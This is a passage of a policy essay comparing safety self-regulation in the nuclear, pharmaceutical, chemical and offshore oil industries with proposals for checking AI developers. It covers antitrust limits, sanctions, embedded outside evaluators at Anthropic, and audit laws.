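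### Why INPO caused little antitrust trouble

There appears to be no published antitrust clearance for INPO, so it is unclear whether it ever sought one. Smaller groups of nuclear companies have sought clearance. In 2012 the Justice Department said it would not challenge the STARS Alliance, through which seven operators of similar plants planned to share staff, parts and good practices. May (2012) reports in *U.S. Will Not Challenge Nuclear Power Plant Operator Collaboration* that the Department considered whether the cooperation would lower costs, increase output or improve safety. In 1992 the Department had cleared joint research by 16 utilities on reactor designs (Justice Department, 1992).

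INPO probably needed antitrust clearance less than AI developers would. It does not set prices or limit how much electricity its members produce. Members may not use its information for commercial advantage, and it excludes data on costs and electricity sales where sharing would be inappropriate. Its power to suspend members raises more concern, because a suspended member could lose its insurance and have to close its plant, much as losing computing power could stop an AI developer. But INPO has had little reason to exclude anyone, because an operator outside the system would endanger the rest.

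Most utilities also had regional monopolies in 1979. A household in Philadelphia could not switch to a utility in Chicago, so neither finding fault with the Peach Bottom plant nor sharing a better maintenance method would affect how many customers a Chicago evaluator's utility had. AI customers can switch providers in minutes, which affects antitrust risk and weakens AI companies' motive to help their rivals.

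Suppose a system of mutual inspection costs an AI developer $2 million a year and lowers the annual chance of a serious accident at a rival by one percentage point. If such an accident would cost the developer $500 million through new restrictions and lost public trust, the inspections are worth $5 million a year to it. But if the developer would also gain $400 million of business from the rival, its net loss would be $100 million and the inspections would be worth $1 million a year, less than they cost. The developer would have a much stronger reason to join if it feared a catastrophe that would leave no customers for it to gain.

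Competition need not end an existing system for sharing safety information. INPO reported in 2007 that its members had agreed to keep sharing after many of them began to compete in electricity markets. However, they were selling the same electricity as before and had little to hide about how they made it. James Ellis, a former chief executive of INPO, said that INPO could be hard to copy because, among other differences, the nuclear industry had near-identical technology, no trade secrets, weaker competition and a single accident that transformed it. An engineer visiting a rival AI company might learn how to build a better model. An AI institute would therefore probably need more permanent staff and fewer visitors from competitors, but it would then lose some of the current expertise that makes peer review valuable.

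The attack on Hugging Face may have given AI developers some sense of a shared fate. But no US agency can halt an AI developer's work as the NRC halted operations at Peach Bottom. Nuclear operators also had a commercial reason to follow INPO's advice, because a reactor that avoids emergency shutdowns sells more electricity. An AI developer that delays a model after a bad evaluation, however, loses revenue immediately.

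## Medicines: standards drafted by companies and regulators together

A drug company also loses revenue while it tests a product, but in most countries it can't sell a medicine until a regulator approves it. The regulator therefore has to tell companies how much evidence it will require. Since 1990, regulators and the industry's trade associations have worked out many of these requirements together, in what is now the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH).

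ICH was founded by the regulators of Europe, Japan and the United States, along with an association of research-based drug companies from each region. The American regulator is the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). When testing rules differed, a company that wanted to sell a medicine in all three regions might have to repeat a study because one regulator required a longer one. According to FDA's *Procedure for Review and Clearance of ICH Guidelines* (2024), ICH aims to prevent duplicate clinical trials and reduce animal testing. It has issued about 70 guidelines, and more than 700 experts contribute to new and revised ones.

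ICH was an informal conference until October 2015, when it became an association under Swiss law. Lindström-Gommers (2016) writes in *ICH Reform* that the members made the change to separate the regulators' decisions more clearly from the role of the companies they regulate, admit more countries and industries, publish more about their work, and rely less on industry money. Associations of generic and non-prescription drug makers soon became full members.

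In 2020, six of ICH's 17 members were industry associations (Lindstrom, Bonelli and Szepessy, *Introduction to the ICH guideline development process*, 2020). That is slightly more than the one-third share that ANSI's rules normally allow any one group on a safety standard, but the associations cannot vote on adopting a guideline. No patients' group was a member, so patients had to rely on regulators to consult them. By November 2025, ICH had grown to 25 members and 41 observers (RQA, *International Council for Harmonisation (ICH) Assembly Welcomes New Members and Observers*, 2025).

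### From proposal to national rule

A guideline goes through five numbered steps after the Assembly, which includes every member, has chosen the topic.

| Stage | What happens | Industry's role | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a topic | Members and observers submit proposals once a year | Proposes and ranks topics | Assembly by consensus, or a vote of regulators if there is none |
| Step 1 | A working group drafts the guideline | Helps write the draft and signs it | Lead experts of all the organisations in the group |
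| Step 2 | ICH endorses the draft | Takes part in the Assembly's decision | Assembly, then regulators separately |
| Step 3 | Regulators collect public comments and the group revises the draft | Comments and helps revise | Regulators' experts |
| Step 4 | ICH adopts the final guideline | None | Regulators |
| Step 5 | Each regulator puts the guideline into effect | Applies it in its studies | Each regulator |

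Companies have most influence in the first three steps. The rapporteur, who leads the drafting, may come from industry or from a regulator, according to EUPATI's *International Council on Harmonisation (ICH)*. An industry association can also delay a draft by refusing to sign it at Step 1. If the group cannot agree, its regulatory chair takes the dispute to ICH's Management Committee, where industry also has seats. When regulators vote alone at Step 4, the text may contain compromises that companies obtained years earlier.

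Regulators have ways to resist this influence. When the rapporteur comes from industry, the regulatory chair can call a meeting of regulators alone. The FDA normally has two experts in each group, and they must consult colleagues before they sign. But EFPIA, the European drug companies' association, had more than 60 experts in the working groups in 2024.

At Step 5, the FDA publishes the guideline as its own guidance. ICH's rules allow it to make only minor editorial changes, and larger changes need the approval of all the ICH parties. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, by contrast, adds its own conditions to the engineering code that it makes binding. The FDA's guidance is not binding, so a drug company can propose another way to satisfy the law, much as an aircraft manufacturer can propose an alternative to DO-178C.

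### How many patients are enough

ICH's E1 guideline covers medicines that people take for more than six months for non-life-threatening conditions, such as arthritis. It recommends how many people should take the medicine in trials before a regulator decides whether it is safe enough to sell. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) published the text as *ICH Topic E 1 Population Exposure* (1995).

The numbers come partly from a probability calculation. If a medicine harms a proportion *r* of the people who take it, the chance that a trial with *n* patients includes no harmed patient is (1 − *r*)^*n*. With 100 patients and a risk of 3 percent, this chance is 0.97^100, or about 5 percent. So if 100 people take the medicine for a year and none suffers a serious side effect, the true one-year risk is probably no higher than 3 percent, which is the figure E1 gives. The same calculation produces the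 other rates in the table.

| Patients | Length of treatment | Side effect that the trials have a 95 percent chance of including at least once |
|---|---|---|
| About 1,500 | Any, including short use | 1 patient in 500 |
| 300 to 600 | Six months | 1 in 100 to 1 in 200 |
| 100 | One year | About 1 in 33 |

E1 requires fewer patients for longer treatment because most side effects first appear within a few months. The year-long group is meant to catch side effects that appear later, and the guideline says the group's size is "to a large extent a judgement". A 3 percent risk is large enough to harm 3,000 people if 100,000 took the medicine for a year.

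The trials will usually miss rare side effects. If a medicine harms 1 patient in 10,000, there is only a 14 percent chance that even one of 1,500 trial patients will be harmed, and doctors might not attribute a single case to the medicine. If a million people later took it, about 100 would be harmed. E1 says trials are not expected to measure side effects that occur in fewer than 1 patient in 1,000. Regulators have to look for those after approval.

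Companies need to study more patients if animal studies or similar medicines suggest a delayed danger, or if the expected benefit is small. They may need fewer if the disease is rare. The regulators kept some differences. Japan accepted as few as 500 patients in total because it required companies to monitor medicines after approval. The United States and Japan wanted the one-year results before approval, while Europe could accept them afterwards. Australia's regulator, the TGA, later adopted E1 without the section on submitting the one-year results separately, because it wanted all the safety data in the first application.

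Such differences weaken harmonisation only a little, because a company can still plan one set of trials for all these countries. AI regulators could similarly agree on a test for dangerous biological knowledge while disagreeing about which score should block a release.

### Updating the rules for clinical trials

ICH's guideline on good clinical practice, E6, covers how companies and doctors run trials, including how they obtain patients' consent, report injuries and keep records. Regulators that accept the same rules can rely on trials from each other's countries. ICH released a draft of the first version for comment in April 1995 and approved the final text just over a year later, in May 1996.

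The latest full revision took much longer. ICH published a paper on the need for reform in 2017, according to Plesner's *New version of ICH GCP Guideline E6(R3) on Good Clinical Practice*, and the Assembly chose the project in June 2019. The document history in ICH's *Guideline for Good Clinical Practice E6(R3)* (2026) shows that the draft was ready for public comment in May 2023 and that regulators adopted the main text on 6 January 2025. It took effect in the European Union in July 2025, about six years after the project began.

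The group took nearly four years to release a public draft, then about 20 months to consider comments and finish. A second annex, which covers matters such as remote data collection and the use of ordinary medical records, went out for comment in November 2024. Regulators adopted it in June 2026, and it takes effect in the European Union in January 2027, according to EMA's *ICH E6 Good clinical practice*.

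A test for frontier models would have to be written faster than this. ChatGPT was released after the E6 project began and had been available for six months when the draft appeared. The revised guideline's structure might help, because it puts general principles in one part and detailed instructions in annexes that ICH can adopt separately. An AI body could likewise keep its principles and replace the detailed tests every few months, much as ASTM's committee can revise its methods for small aircraft without a new FAA regulation. It would still need a faster way to resolve disagreements than waiting for every organisation to sign.

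### Did harmonisation lower the standards?

Companies save time on long-term toxicity studies, in which researchers give animals a medicine for months and look for damage. *Transnational pharmacogovernance* compares how long these studies must last in several countries. Before ICH, Canada required 18 months and Japan 12. Both now accept 6, as Europe does. The United States required 12 months until 2013 and 9 afterwards. A company that once needed an 18-month study for Canada can finish a year sooner and use the same study in Japan and Europe. It also keeps fewer animals in long studies.

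The same figures can support the opposite conclusion, because Canada and Japan moved to the shortest period. In a 2002 paper, *Progress, innovation and regulatory science in drug development*, the sociologists Abraham and Reed examined the toxicology standards that ICH wrote in the 1990s. They argued that regulators and large drug companies had used the promise of innovation to justify a "lowering and loosening" of those standards. They saw no sound scientific basis for the claim that the changes preserved safety, and thought patients were very unlikely to have benefited.

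Abraham later made a similar criticism of the tests for whether medicines cause cancer. ICH had allowed companies to replace some long studies in ordinary mice with shorter ones in genetically engineered mice. In *Science, politics, and health in the brave new world*, Abraham and Ballinger (2012) drew on more than 50 interviews and on documents from Europe and the United States. They concluded that regulators had let the industry shape the studies meant to show whether the new tests worked. If so, companies influenced both the rule and the evidence for it, which is more serious regulatory capture than lobbying for an easier rule.

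Defenders of shorter testing reply that some of the old tests gave regulators very little information. For example, companies used to give animals a single large dose of a new medicine to find out how much would kill them. NC3Rs, a British organisation that promotes alternatives to animal experiments, worked with AstraZeneca and 17 other companies to compare results from such tests. They found that the tests were of little use for identifying damage to major organs or setting doses for later studies, and that other studies already provided the useful information. Regulators then dropped the requirement.

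The two-year cancer study in rats is a more instructive case, because regulators checked the industry's claim before changing the rule. In 2011 PhRMA, the American companies' association, published an analysis suggesting that quicker methods could predict about a third of the results of rodent studies (Gaffney, 2013, *ICH Lays Out Roadmap for Exempting Certain Studies from Rodent Carcinogenicity Testing*). The data covered 182 compounds from 13 companies. From 2013 to 2020, ICH studied whether the evidence already available about a medicine could predict the outcome and value of the rat study (*ICH S1 prospective evaluation study*, 2024). Since 2022, companies have been able to use such evidence to argue that a rat study would add nothing to what regulators know about the risk to people.

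This reply is convincing for the single-dose test and fairly convincing for some rat studies. It does not answer Abraham and Reed's criticism of the 1990s as a whole, because showing that one test was useless does not show that another could safely be cut from 18 months to 6. Even if researchers examined 150 medicines and found none for which the longer study would have changed the regulator's decision, the study could still matter for up to 2 percent of medicines, by the same calculation as in E1. Whether to keep it depends on how much harm those medicines would do and how many patients would suffer while waiting for other medicines.

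AI developers will also want to drop slow or expensive tests. A regulator could require them to run the old and new tests side by side, with an independent body recording the new test's prediction before anyone saw the old test's result. The developers would supply the models but not choose which comparisons to report. The regulator couldn't spend seven years comparing the tests, so it would have to accept weaker evidence than ICH had or keep the old test for longer.

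### Rules of evidence and limits on output

ICH brings together competitors that sell similar products and hold valuable secrets, but its guidelines raise fewer antitrust problems than a pacing agreement would, partly because regulators take part throughout and adopt the final text. A drug company that argues for a shorter animal study is asking a public authority to change its own requirements. This is much closer to the lobbying the Supreme Court protected in *Noerr* than to the steel companies' vote on a private code in *Allied Tube*.

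Drug companies are represented in ICH by industry associations rather than as individual members. This helps prevent a few companies from controlling the process, especially now that generic drug makers have their own association in ICH. But it gives limited legal protection, because associations can also break antitrust law, as *Radiant Burners* and *Hydrolevel* showed, and many of the experts involved work for competing companies.

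The subject of the guidelines matters more. E1 recommends how much evidence companies should submit when they apply for approval. It does not cover which diseases they work on, how many medicines they develop, when they apply or what they charge, and any company can test more patients than it recommends. In 2020, six drug companies wanted to share information about their factory capacity for antibodies. That information did concern output, and they asked the Justice Department first.

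An example shows the difference between a rule of evidence and a limit on output. Companies A and B are developing similar arthritis medicines. A begins treating its 100 patients on 1 January, and B begins on 1 June. Under E1, both need a year of results, so A has them in January of the following year and B in June. The rule delays both medicines, but A keeps its five-month lead, and regulators learn something about long-term safety from each trial.

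Suppose A and B agree that neither will apply for approval before June. A already has complete results but waits five months to apply. Patients wait longer for the first new medicine, B no longer has to catch up, and nobody learns anything more about safety. An antitrust court would treat this second agreement very differently, even if the companies said they wanted to avoid rushing.

Rules about what evidence companies must provide can therefore slow an industry without an agreement about speed. If a government required 60 days of testing for every new AI model, each developer would release its models later, without having to discuss its timetable with competitors. Such a rule could achieve part of what supporters of pacing want, but less than a limit on training would, because developers could keep building the next model during the tests.

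Companies could still misuse an arrangement like ICH. Established drug makers might ask for larger trials that a small competitor could not afford, or their experts might discuss launch dates after a meeting. Regulators' presence at the meeting would not make such a discussion lawful, as the ruling against the oil companies in *Socony-Vacuum* shows. But regulators can reject a requirement that serves only to exclude a rival, and small companies can object to it during the public consultation.

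### What AI lacks

Drug companies follow ICH's guidelines because a regulator can refuse to approve their products. In most countries, AI developers need no such approval. Europe's AI standards bodies already include company employees in their work, but a developer does not need a regulator's permission to release a general-purpose model there. Without that requirement, regulators could copy ICH's five steps and still produce a guideline that developers were free to ignore. The procedure would be much more useful under a law like the one Amodei proposed in November.

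The frontier AI industry also has very few companies. EFPIA includes 38 leading drug companies as direct members and many smaller ones, so its position has to combine many interests. An association of frontier developers might have half a dozen members, whose position could amount to an agreement among the market leaders. Regulators would need to give small developers and publishers of open-weight models their own places in the working groups from the start, instead of waiting 25 years, as ICH did with generic drug makers.

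Drug regulators know fairly well what harms they are counting. ICH maintains a standard medical vocabulary, MedDRA, so that doctors in different countries can report the same injury under the same name. Trials can also compare patients taking a medicine with similar patients taking a placebo, which helps show how many injuries would have happened without the medicine. AI has no settled equivalent for many of its most serious dangers. Two evaluators can disagree about whether a model gave "substantial" help with a pathogen, or whether an agent that ignored an instruction was out of control or just confused. A common vocabulary for incidents would be a sensible first project for an AI body, and it would not restrict any company's output.

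E1's arithmetic would not fit AI safety even with better definitions. Regulators can accept that trials miss a side effect that affects 1 patient in 10,000, because each case harms one person and doctors may notice the pattern before it harms many more. If 1 user in 10,000 obtained working instructions for a dangerous pathogen, it would be far too late by the time anyone noticed a pattern.

Attackers also look for ways to make a model cause harm, whereas patients do not look for the circumstances in which a medicine will harm them. Suppose each attempt to defeat a model's safeguards has a 3 in 1,000 chance of success. A tester who makes 100 attempts has a 74 percent chance of seeing none succeed, while an attacker who makes 1,000 has a 95 percent chance of succeeding at least once. A real attacker would probably do better by learning from failed attempts. An AI version of E1 would have to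 specify how many attempts testers must make, how long they must keep trying and how skilled they must be.

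## How compliance with a joint AI standard could be checked and enforced

A standard that sets how many attempts testers must make achieves little if nobody checks whether they made them, or if nothing happens when they didn't. The best evidence on what happens without penalties comes from the chemical industry, whose safety programme ran for more than a decade without compulsory outside checks.

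### The chemical industry's programme

The chemical industry's Responsible Care program began in 1989, five years after a gas leak from a Union Carbide plant killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India. Polls showed that most Americans did not distinguish between chemical companies, so careful companies shared the blame. The industry's main trade association required every member to adopt more than 100 management practices. Members had to keep reducing waste, but not by any set amount, and a plan to save office paper could count. Each company assessed its own progress every year, and its chief executive signed the assessment.

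King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, studied the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme using data on 3,606 facilities owned by about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. The programme had 130 member firms in 1990 and 160 in 1996. Members owned about a third of the facilities, and the other firms served as the comparison group.

Factories had to report their releases of toxic chemicals to the government, whether or not their owners belonged to the programme. King and Lenox weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then predicted each factory's emissions from its size and type of product, and measured how far its actual emissions were above or below the prediction. Even a large factory could therefore count as clean if it emitted less than predicted.

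Firms that joined tended to pollute more than similar firms that did not. In one statistical model, members then improved more slowly than non-members, but the difference was not statistically significant in a second model that controlled for lasting differences between firms. The safest conclusion is that members improved no faster than non-members. Emissions from the whole industry fell by nearly half, so a member could truthfully report a large reduction that it would probably have made without joining.

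King and Lenox think some firms joined to protect themselves from criticism and then did little. One of the association's directors described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association had never expelled a member for breaking the codes, partly because antitrust law limits the penalties competitors can impose on each other.

Firms chose whether to join, so the programme would look worse than it was if those with hard-to-clean plants were more likely to do so. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, tried to correct for this by using facts about a firm's other plants to predict whether it would join. For example, political pressure on a Dow plant in New Jersey might lead Dow to join, but would not directly change emissions at its plant in Louisiana. Their sample covered 2,735 plants from 1988 to 2001. Members' plants did no better than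 comparable ones, and in some analyses their air pollution relative to plant size was 7 to 9 percent worse. A later version of the study put the increase at about 15 percent. The size of the estimate therefore depends heavily on the method, but neither version found a benefit.

From 2005 the programme required members to have outside certification. Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) compared changes at members' plants after that date with changes at other plants. The published study, *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, covers 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and finds no discernible average effect on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic, in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, found no significant effect on the number or severity of accidents at 1,136 facilities over the same years. Serious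 accidents are rare, so that study could have missed a modest improvement.

A likely reason is that certifiers checked whether a company had the required management system, and a company can have a complete system and still pollute. An auditor who confirmed only that an AI developer had a testing policy would have the same problem. To avoid this, the auditor would need to repeat some of the tests.

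### Offshore oil after Deepwater Horizon

On 20 April 2010 a blowout at a BP well in the Gulf of Mexico destroyed the Deepwater Horizon rig and killed 11 workers. The government suspended deepwater drilling for several months, so companies uninvolved in the accident lost money, as nuclear operators had after Three Mile Island. In January 2011 the presidential commission on the spill recommended that the industry create a safety institute modelled on the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). It wanted the institute to be separate from the American Petroleum Institute (API), because it thought lobbying compromised API's work on safety standards.

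The industry put its new Center for Offshore Safety inside API anyway. Members share lessons from incidents and send the Center safety data, which it publishes in combined form. But the Center does not grade its members as INPO does, and no insurer charges them more for a bad evaluation.

In October 2010 the offshore regulator made API's voluntary practice for safety management compulsory, and since June 2015 it has required operators to hire accredited outside auditors. The Center accredits those auditors, so the industry still influences who inspects it. A National Academies committee found in 2023 that offshore safety had improved since 2010, but unevenly. Nobody can say how much of this improvement the Center achieved, because the regulations changed at about the same time.

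Oil companies also had more reason to keep secrets from each other than nuclear operators did, since they compete for drilling rights and develop their own technology. Frontier developers are more like the oil companies in this respect. If they assigned inspections to a body they already control, such as the Frontier Model Forum, they would repeat the choice the commission warned against.

### Six sanctions

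An inspector's finding has to cost the offender something. The table compares the main ways to do this.

| Sanction | Who applies it | What they need to know | When it becomes a boycott by rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expulsion | Industry body | That the member broke the rule, after a fair hearing | If membership provides something a competitor needs |
| Publication | Evaluator, regulator or industry body | Results that outsiders can compare | If rivals also agree not to deal with the company named |
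| Insurance terms | Each insurer | How much a breach adds to likely losses | If developers or insurers jointly arrange a refusal of cover |
| Customer requirements | Each customer | A score or certificate it can trust | If rivals agree to make customers drop a company |
| Liability | Court | What the company did, and what harm followed | Normally never, because a judge decides |
| Loss of a licence | Government | Evidence that would survive an appeal | If competitors run the licensing board without real state supervision |

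**Expulsion** deters violations only if membership is worth more than compliance costs. Jennifer Nash, who studied trade associations' environmental codes, notes that companies get many of an association's benefits, such as its lobbying, without joining. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self regulation of environmental externalities*, adds that the industry as a whole often suffers when self-regulation fails. If a standard costs an AI developer $10 million a year and membership is worth $4 million, the developer is $6 million better off ignoring the standard and being expelled. If the other members raised the value of membership to $50 million by reserving computing power for each other, expulsion would be a serious threat, but it would also be much more likely to be an unlawful boycott.

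**Publishing test results** carries less legal risk. In *Schachar v. American Academy of Ophthalmology* (1989), eye surgeons sued a professional body that had called a new operation experimental. A federal appeals court ruled for the academy because it had only expressed an opinion and had not stopped anyone from performing the operation. An AI standards body could similarly announce that a model had failed a test and let customers decide what to do.

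Published results are most useful if they cover non-members too. King and Lenox could evaluate Responsible Care only because the law made every sizeable factory report its emissions. They concluded that enforcement may need "informed outsiders", who can investigate individual companies and have no stake in the result. A law requiring all frontier developers to report the same test results would give outsiders a similar record for AI.

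An insurer could charge a developer more for breaching the standard, without any agreement among developers. If cutting corners raised the annual chance of a $1 billion claim from 0.5 percent to 1 percent, the expected loss would rise by $5 million, and the premium should rise by at least as much. But a developer that saved $20 million by cutting corners would still gain by paying an extra $5 million. Insurers also have few past AI losses to estimate these risks from. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that several large US insurers wanted permission to exclude AI risks from ordinary business policies. Such exclusions would remove the insurers' reason to inspect developers, unless a law made developers buy cover.

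**Customers** could enforce a joint AI standard if each bank or hospital decided for itself to buy only models that had passed a joint test. A government that did the same would have even more influence. The payment card industry already enforces a jointly written standard through separate contracts. Visa, Mastercard and three other card companies founded a council in 2006 that writes rules for protecting card data, but each company, rather than the council, enforces those rules on shops.

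Companies can also face **liability** for breaking a voluntary promise. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive customers, and in January 2014 it announced settlements with 12 companies that had falsely claimed to be current participants in a US–EU privacy programme. It could use the same power against a developer that advertised compliance with a safety standard it ignored. However, courts act only after something has gone wrong, and a developer could not pay for the damage from the worst accidents.

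Losing a licence is the strongest sanction because it stops the company's income, as the shutdown of the Peach Bottom nuclear plant did. Frontier developers in the United States have no general licence that could be withdrawn. Until they do, it is safest for competitors to agree only on the test, and for customers, insurers, courts and governments to decide separately how to respond when a developer fails it.

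### Evaluators inside the company

Enforcing a standard starts with detecting breaches. Amodei wants embedded evaluators to verify that developers keep their safety commitments, report incidents, and assess both how models are trained and how the finished models behave. He compares them to the government supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. Unlike bank supervisors, who work for an authority that can order a bank to change, embedded evaluators can only report what they find.

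Anthropic's main evaluator is METR, a non-profit organisation in Berkeley that measures what AI systems can do. On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced that six METR employees had office space, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk-assessment teams. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that they cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, the company withholds the architecture because evaluators may also work for its rivals, but generally tries to share it when there is a strong enough reason.

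METR can publish its findings on risks, incidents and company practices without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic can require METR to remove information in narrow categories defined in advance, but METR can say publicly if it thinks a removal is unjustified. These terms followed a dispute, and days earlier Reuters had reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what outside reviewers published.

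Other evaluators have less freedom. Anthropic plans three levels of access:

1. Evaluators investigate a narrow question and need permission to publish.
2. They receive more information and can publish without permission, subject to removals they can dispute.
3. They have access similar to an employee's, with similar publication rights to the second level.

METR is at the third level. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is at the first and is reviewing the material on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Describing all of a company's outside reviewers as "embedded evaluators" can therefore be misleading, since some of them may need the company's permission to speak.

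### Who pays the evaluators

METR funds this work itself and says it accepts no money from AI companies or their executives. However, The American Conservative notes that one of METR's funders, Open Philanthropy, was co-founded by Holden Karnofsky, who now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. A second evaluator without such ties would make METR's conclusions easier to trust, although these ties do not show that METR has softened a finding.

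Anthropic's other large evaluator, the consulting company Accenture, has a more direct conflict of interest. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, leads the work, and Anthropic pays for it. The American Conservative says that Anthropic is paying Accenture $1 billion over five years, but the Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that each company expects to invest at least that much in the effort. Accenture also sells AI services to businesses, and in December 2025 it announced that about 30,000 of its employees would receive training on Claude.

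On the day Anthropic announced the partnership, more than 100 researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, published a letter on what independence requires. They wrote that evaluators should have no significant other business with frontier developers and receive no payment that depends on their findings. Accenture would have trouble meeting the first condition. Even a fixed fee can influence an evaluator that hopes for a new contract. Anthropic says the money for evaluations should eventually come from pooled or government sources. If every developer paid into a common fund and an independent board chose the evaluators, no developer could dismiss an evaluator for a bad report.

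### What deeper access has found

Three pieces of METR's work on Anthropic show how much access matters. In an evaluation published in September, METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 remotely for 10 business days on five tasks. Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved the final text. METR did not set out to check whether the company had complied with any threshold in its own policies.

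METR had much better access for two reports it published on 5 November. It saw private data, including scores for unreleased models, and interviewed staff. *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but said those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. An outside check should bring disagreements like this to light, since a developer that sets its own threshold has reasons not to notice crossing it. METR could publish its view but couldn't make Anthropic act on it.

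The second report, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), METR found that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

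Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the removals made METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. His second reason is partly persuasive, because publishing ways to speed up development would defeat the purpose of pacing. But the facts that best show whether a company is going too fast will often be the ones its competitors most want, so the public would have to take the evaluator's word for them. A second evaluator or a government agency could read the full evidence in confidence and say whether it agreed.

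McCandlish also said that this work began before the embedding arrangement and was separate from it. The two November reports are therefore evidence that deep access is valuable, but they do not yet show what evaluators find when they work inside a company every day.

### The White House Accord

Each of the six companies that signed the White House Accord of September 2026 promised to control its models' behaviour during training and deployment, to have an internal team check the controls, to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator, and to put an independent board committee in charge of oversight. President Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but it is not legally enforceable. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the White House meeting without signing, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6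 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

The external auditor has to judge whether a company's controls "are operating as intended" (quoted in The Western Journal, *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, 2026). But each company decides what its controls are intended to achieve. If one developer designs a filter to block 60 percent of dangerous requests and another aims for 95 percent, both can pass their audits. Responsible Care had the same weakness because companies chose their own targets.

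The companies have also agreed to meet and set common standards. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the Accord names no common auditor or single test method, so industry would set the standard that auditors eventually apply. The president's signature does not exempt the companies' meetings from antitrust law.

### Audit laws in Illinois and California

Illinois's SB 315 requires annual audits, so a developer covered by it cannot stop inviting auditors after a bad result. The value of an audit still depends on the standard the auditor applies. Under California's SB 53, for example, developers write their own safety frameworks. An auditor who checked a developer against a framework like that would be enforcing a government duty, but mostly by the company's own standard. If a state agency chose the test, the auditor could also find that the framework was too weak.

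California's two more recent laws, SB 813 and AB 1405, began as bills about different parts of this problem. Under an early draft of SB 813, private bodies approved by the state's attorney general would have written the detailed standards and certified AI systems. Certified developers would have gained a defence against some lawsuits over injuries. The 2025 draft of AB 1405 would have required auditors to enrol with a state agency and allowed the public to report their misconduct. It left the audit standard to whatever law or contract required the audit.

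Developers cannot rely on the drafts because the texts that the governor signed were different. Such changes can matter a lot. For example, the legal defence in SB 813's early draft might have let a careless developer use a certificate to protect itself from lawsuits by people it harmed.

### Comparing rivals without exposing their secrets

Auditors who each visit one company cannot tell whether a common standard is working across the industry. Someone has to compare the companies, and an independent body can do this without showing any developer its rivals' data:

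1. Each developer sends the body its test records and incident reports in a common format.
2. The body checks a sample against the original records and repeats some of the tests.
3. It tells each developer its own result in detail.
4. It publishes whether each released model passed, along with combined figures for the industry.

If the testing body publishes only whether a model passed, competitors do not learn how the model's filter works. The body must also keep results for unreleased models confidential, since they could reveal a rival's timetable. Antitrust authorities have looked for other safeguards when companies share information. Under a health care policy that ran from 1996 until they withdrew it in 2023, the US federal antitrust agencies would not normally challenge a survey of prices or wages if a third party ran it, the data were more than three months old, at least five companies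 contributed to each figure, and no company made up more than a quarter of it.

Frontier AI has too few companies to meet such conditions easily. Each developer could subtract its own figure from the total, as the airlines could at O'Hare. If three developers report a total of 60 serious incidents, one that had 10 knows that the other two had 50 between them. The body could publish ranges instead of exact totals, but the public would learn less.

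A mathematical method called secure multiparty computation can hide the figures even from the body that adds them up. A developer with 10 incidents splits that number into three random-looking parts, such as 47, −52 and 15, and sends each part to a different computer. Its rivals, with 20 and 30 incidents, do the same:

| | Computer 1 | Computer 2 | Computer 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer A | 47 | −52 | 15 | 10 |
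| Developer B | −8 | 40 | −12 | 20 |
| Developer C | 61 | −9 | −22 | 30 |
| Sum | 100 | −21 | −19 | 60 |

Each computer reveals only its own sum, and the three sums add up to 60. Real systems choose the parts so that no single part reveals anything about the original number. Employers in Boston have used this kind of method to measure the pay gap between men and women without disclosing their payrolls. The method does not stop a developer from using the total to estimate its rivals' figures, and it cannot detect a false entry. Somebody also still has to read an incident report to judge whether the incident was serious.

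People who read the reports may later work for a competitor. METR deals with part of this risk by separating its embedded team even from colleagues who work with Anthropic on other projects. But if every developer had a separate team of evaluators who shared nothing, nobody could compare the companies. A small central group could receive only the results of agreed tests, while the embedded teams kept the training data and designs confidential. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* reports that Accenture will do similar work for other developers, so it will need the same kind of separation.

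Developers can also end up agreeing on pace through an independent body. If the body told each developer that the others would wait as long as that developer did, it would coordinate them as effectively as a meeting would, and a court could infer an agreement, as the US Supreme Court did with the film distributors in *Interstate Circuit*. The body should therefore report whether a model passed and leave the decision about what happens next to each company, or to a government with the legal power to make it.

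An evaluator's conclusions will also be only as reliable as the records it receives. Boeing's employees knew about the slow pilot response in the simulator, but the FAA did not. An evaluator with access to a developer's internal systems is more likely to find such a result than one that waits for a report. Allowing employees to contact the evaluator privately and protecting them by law from retaliation would also help.
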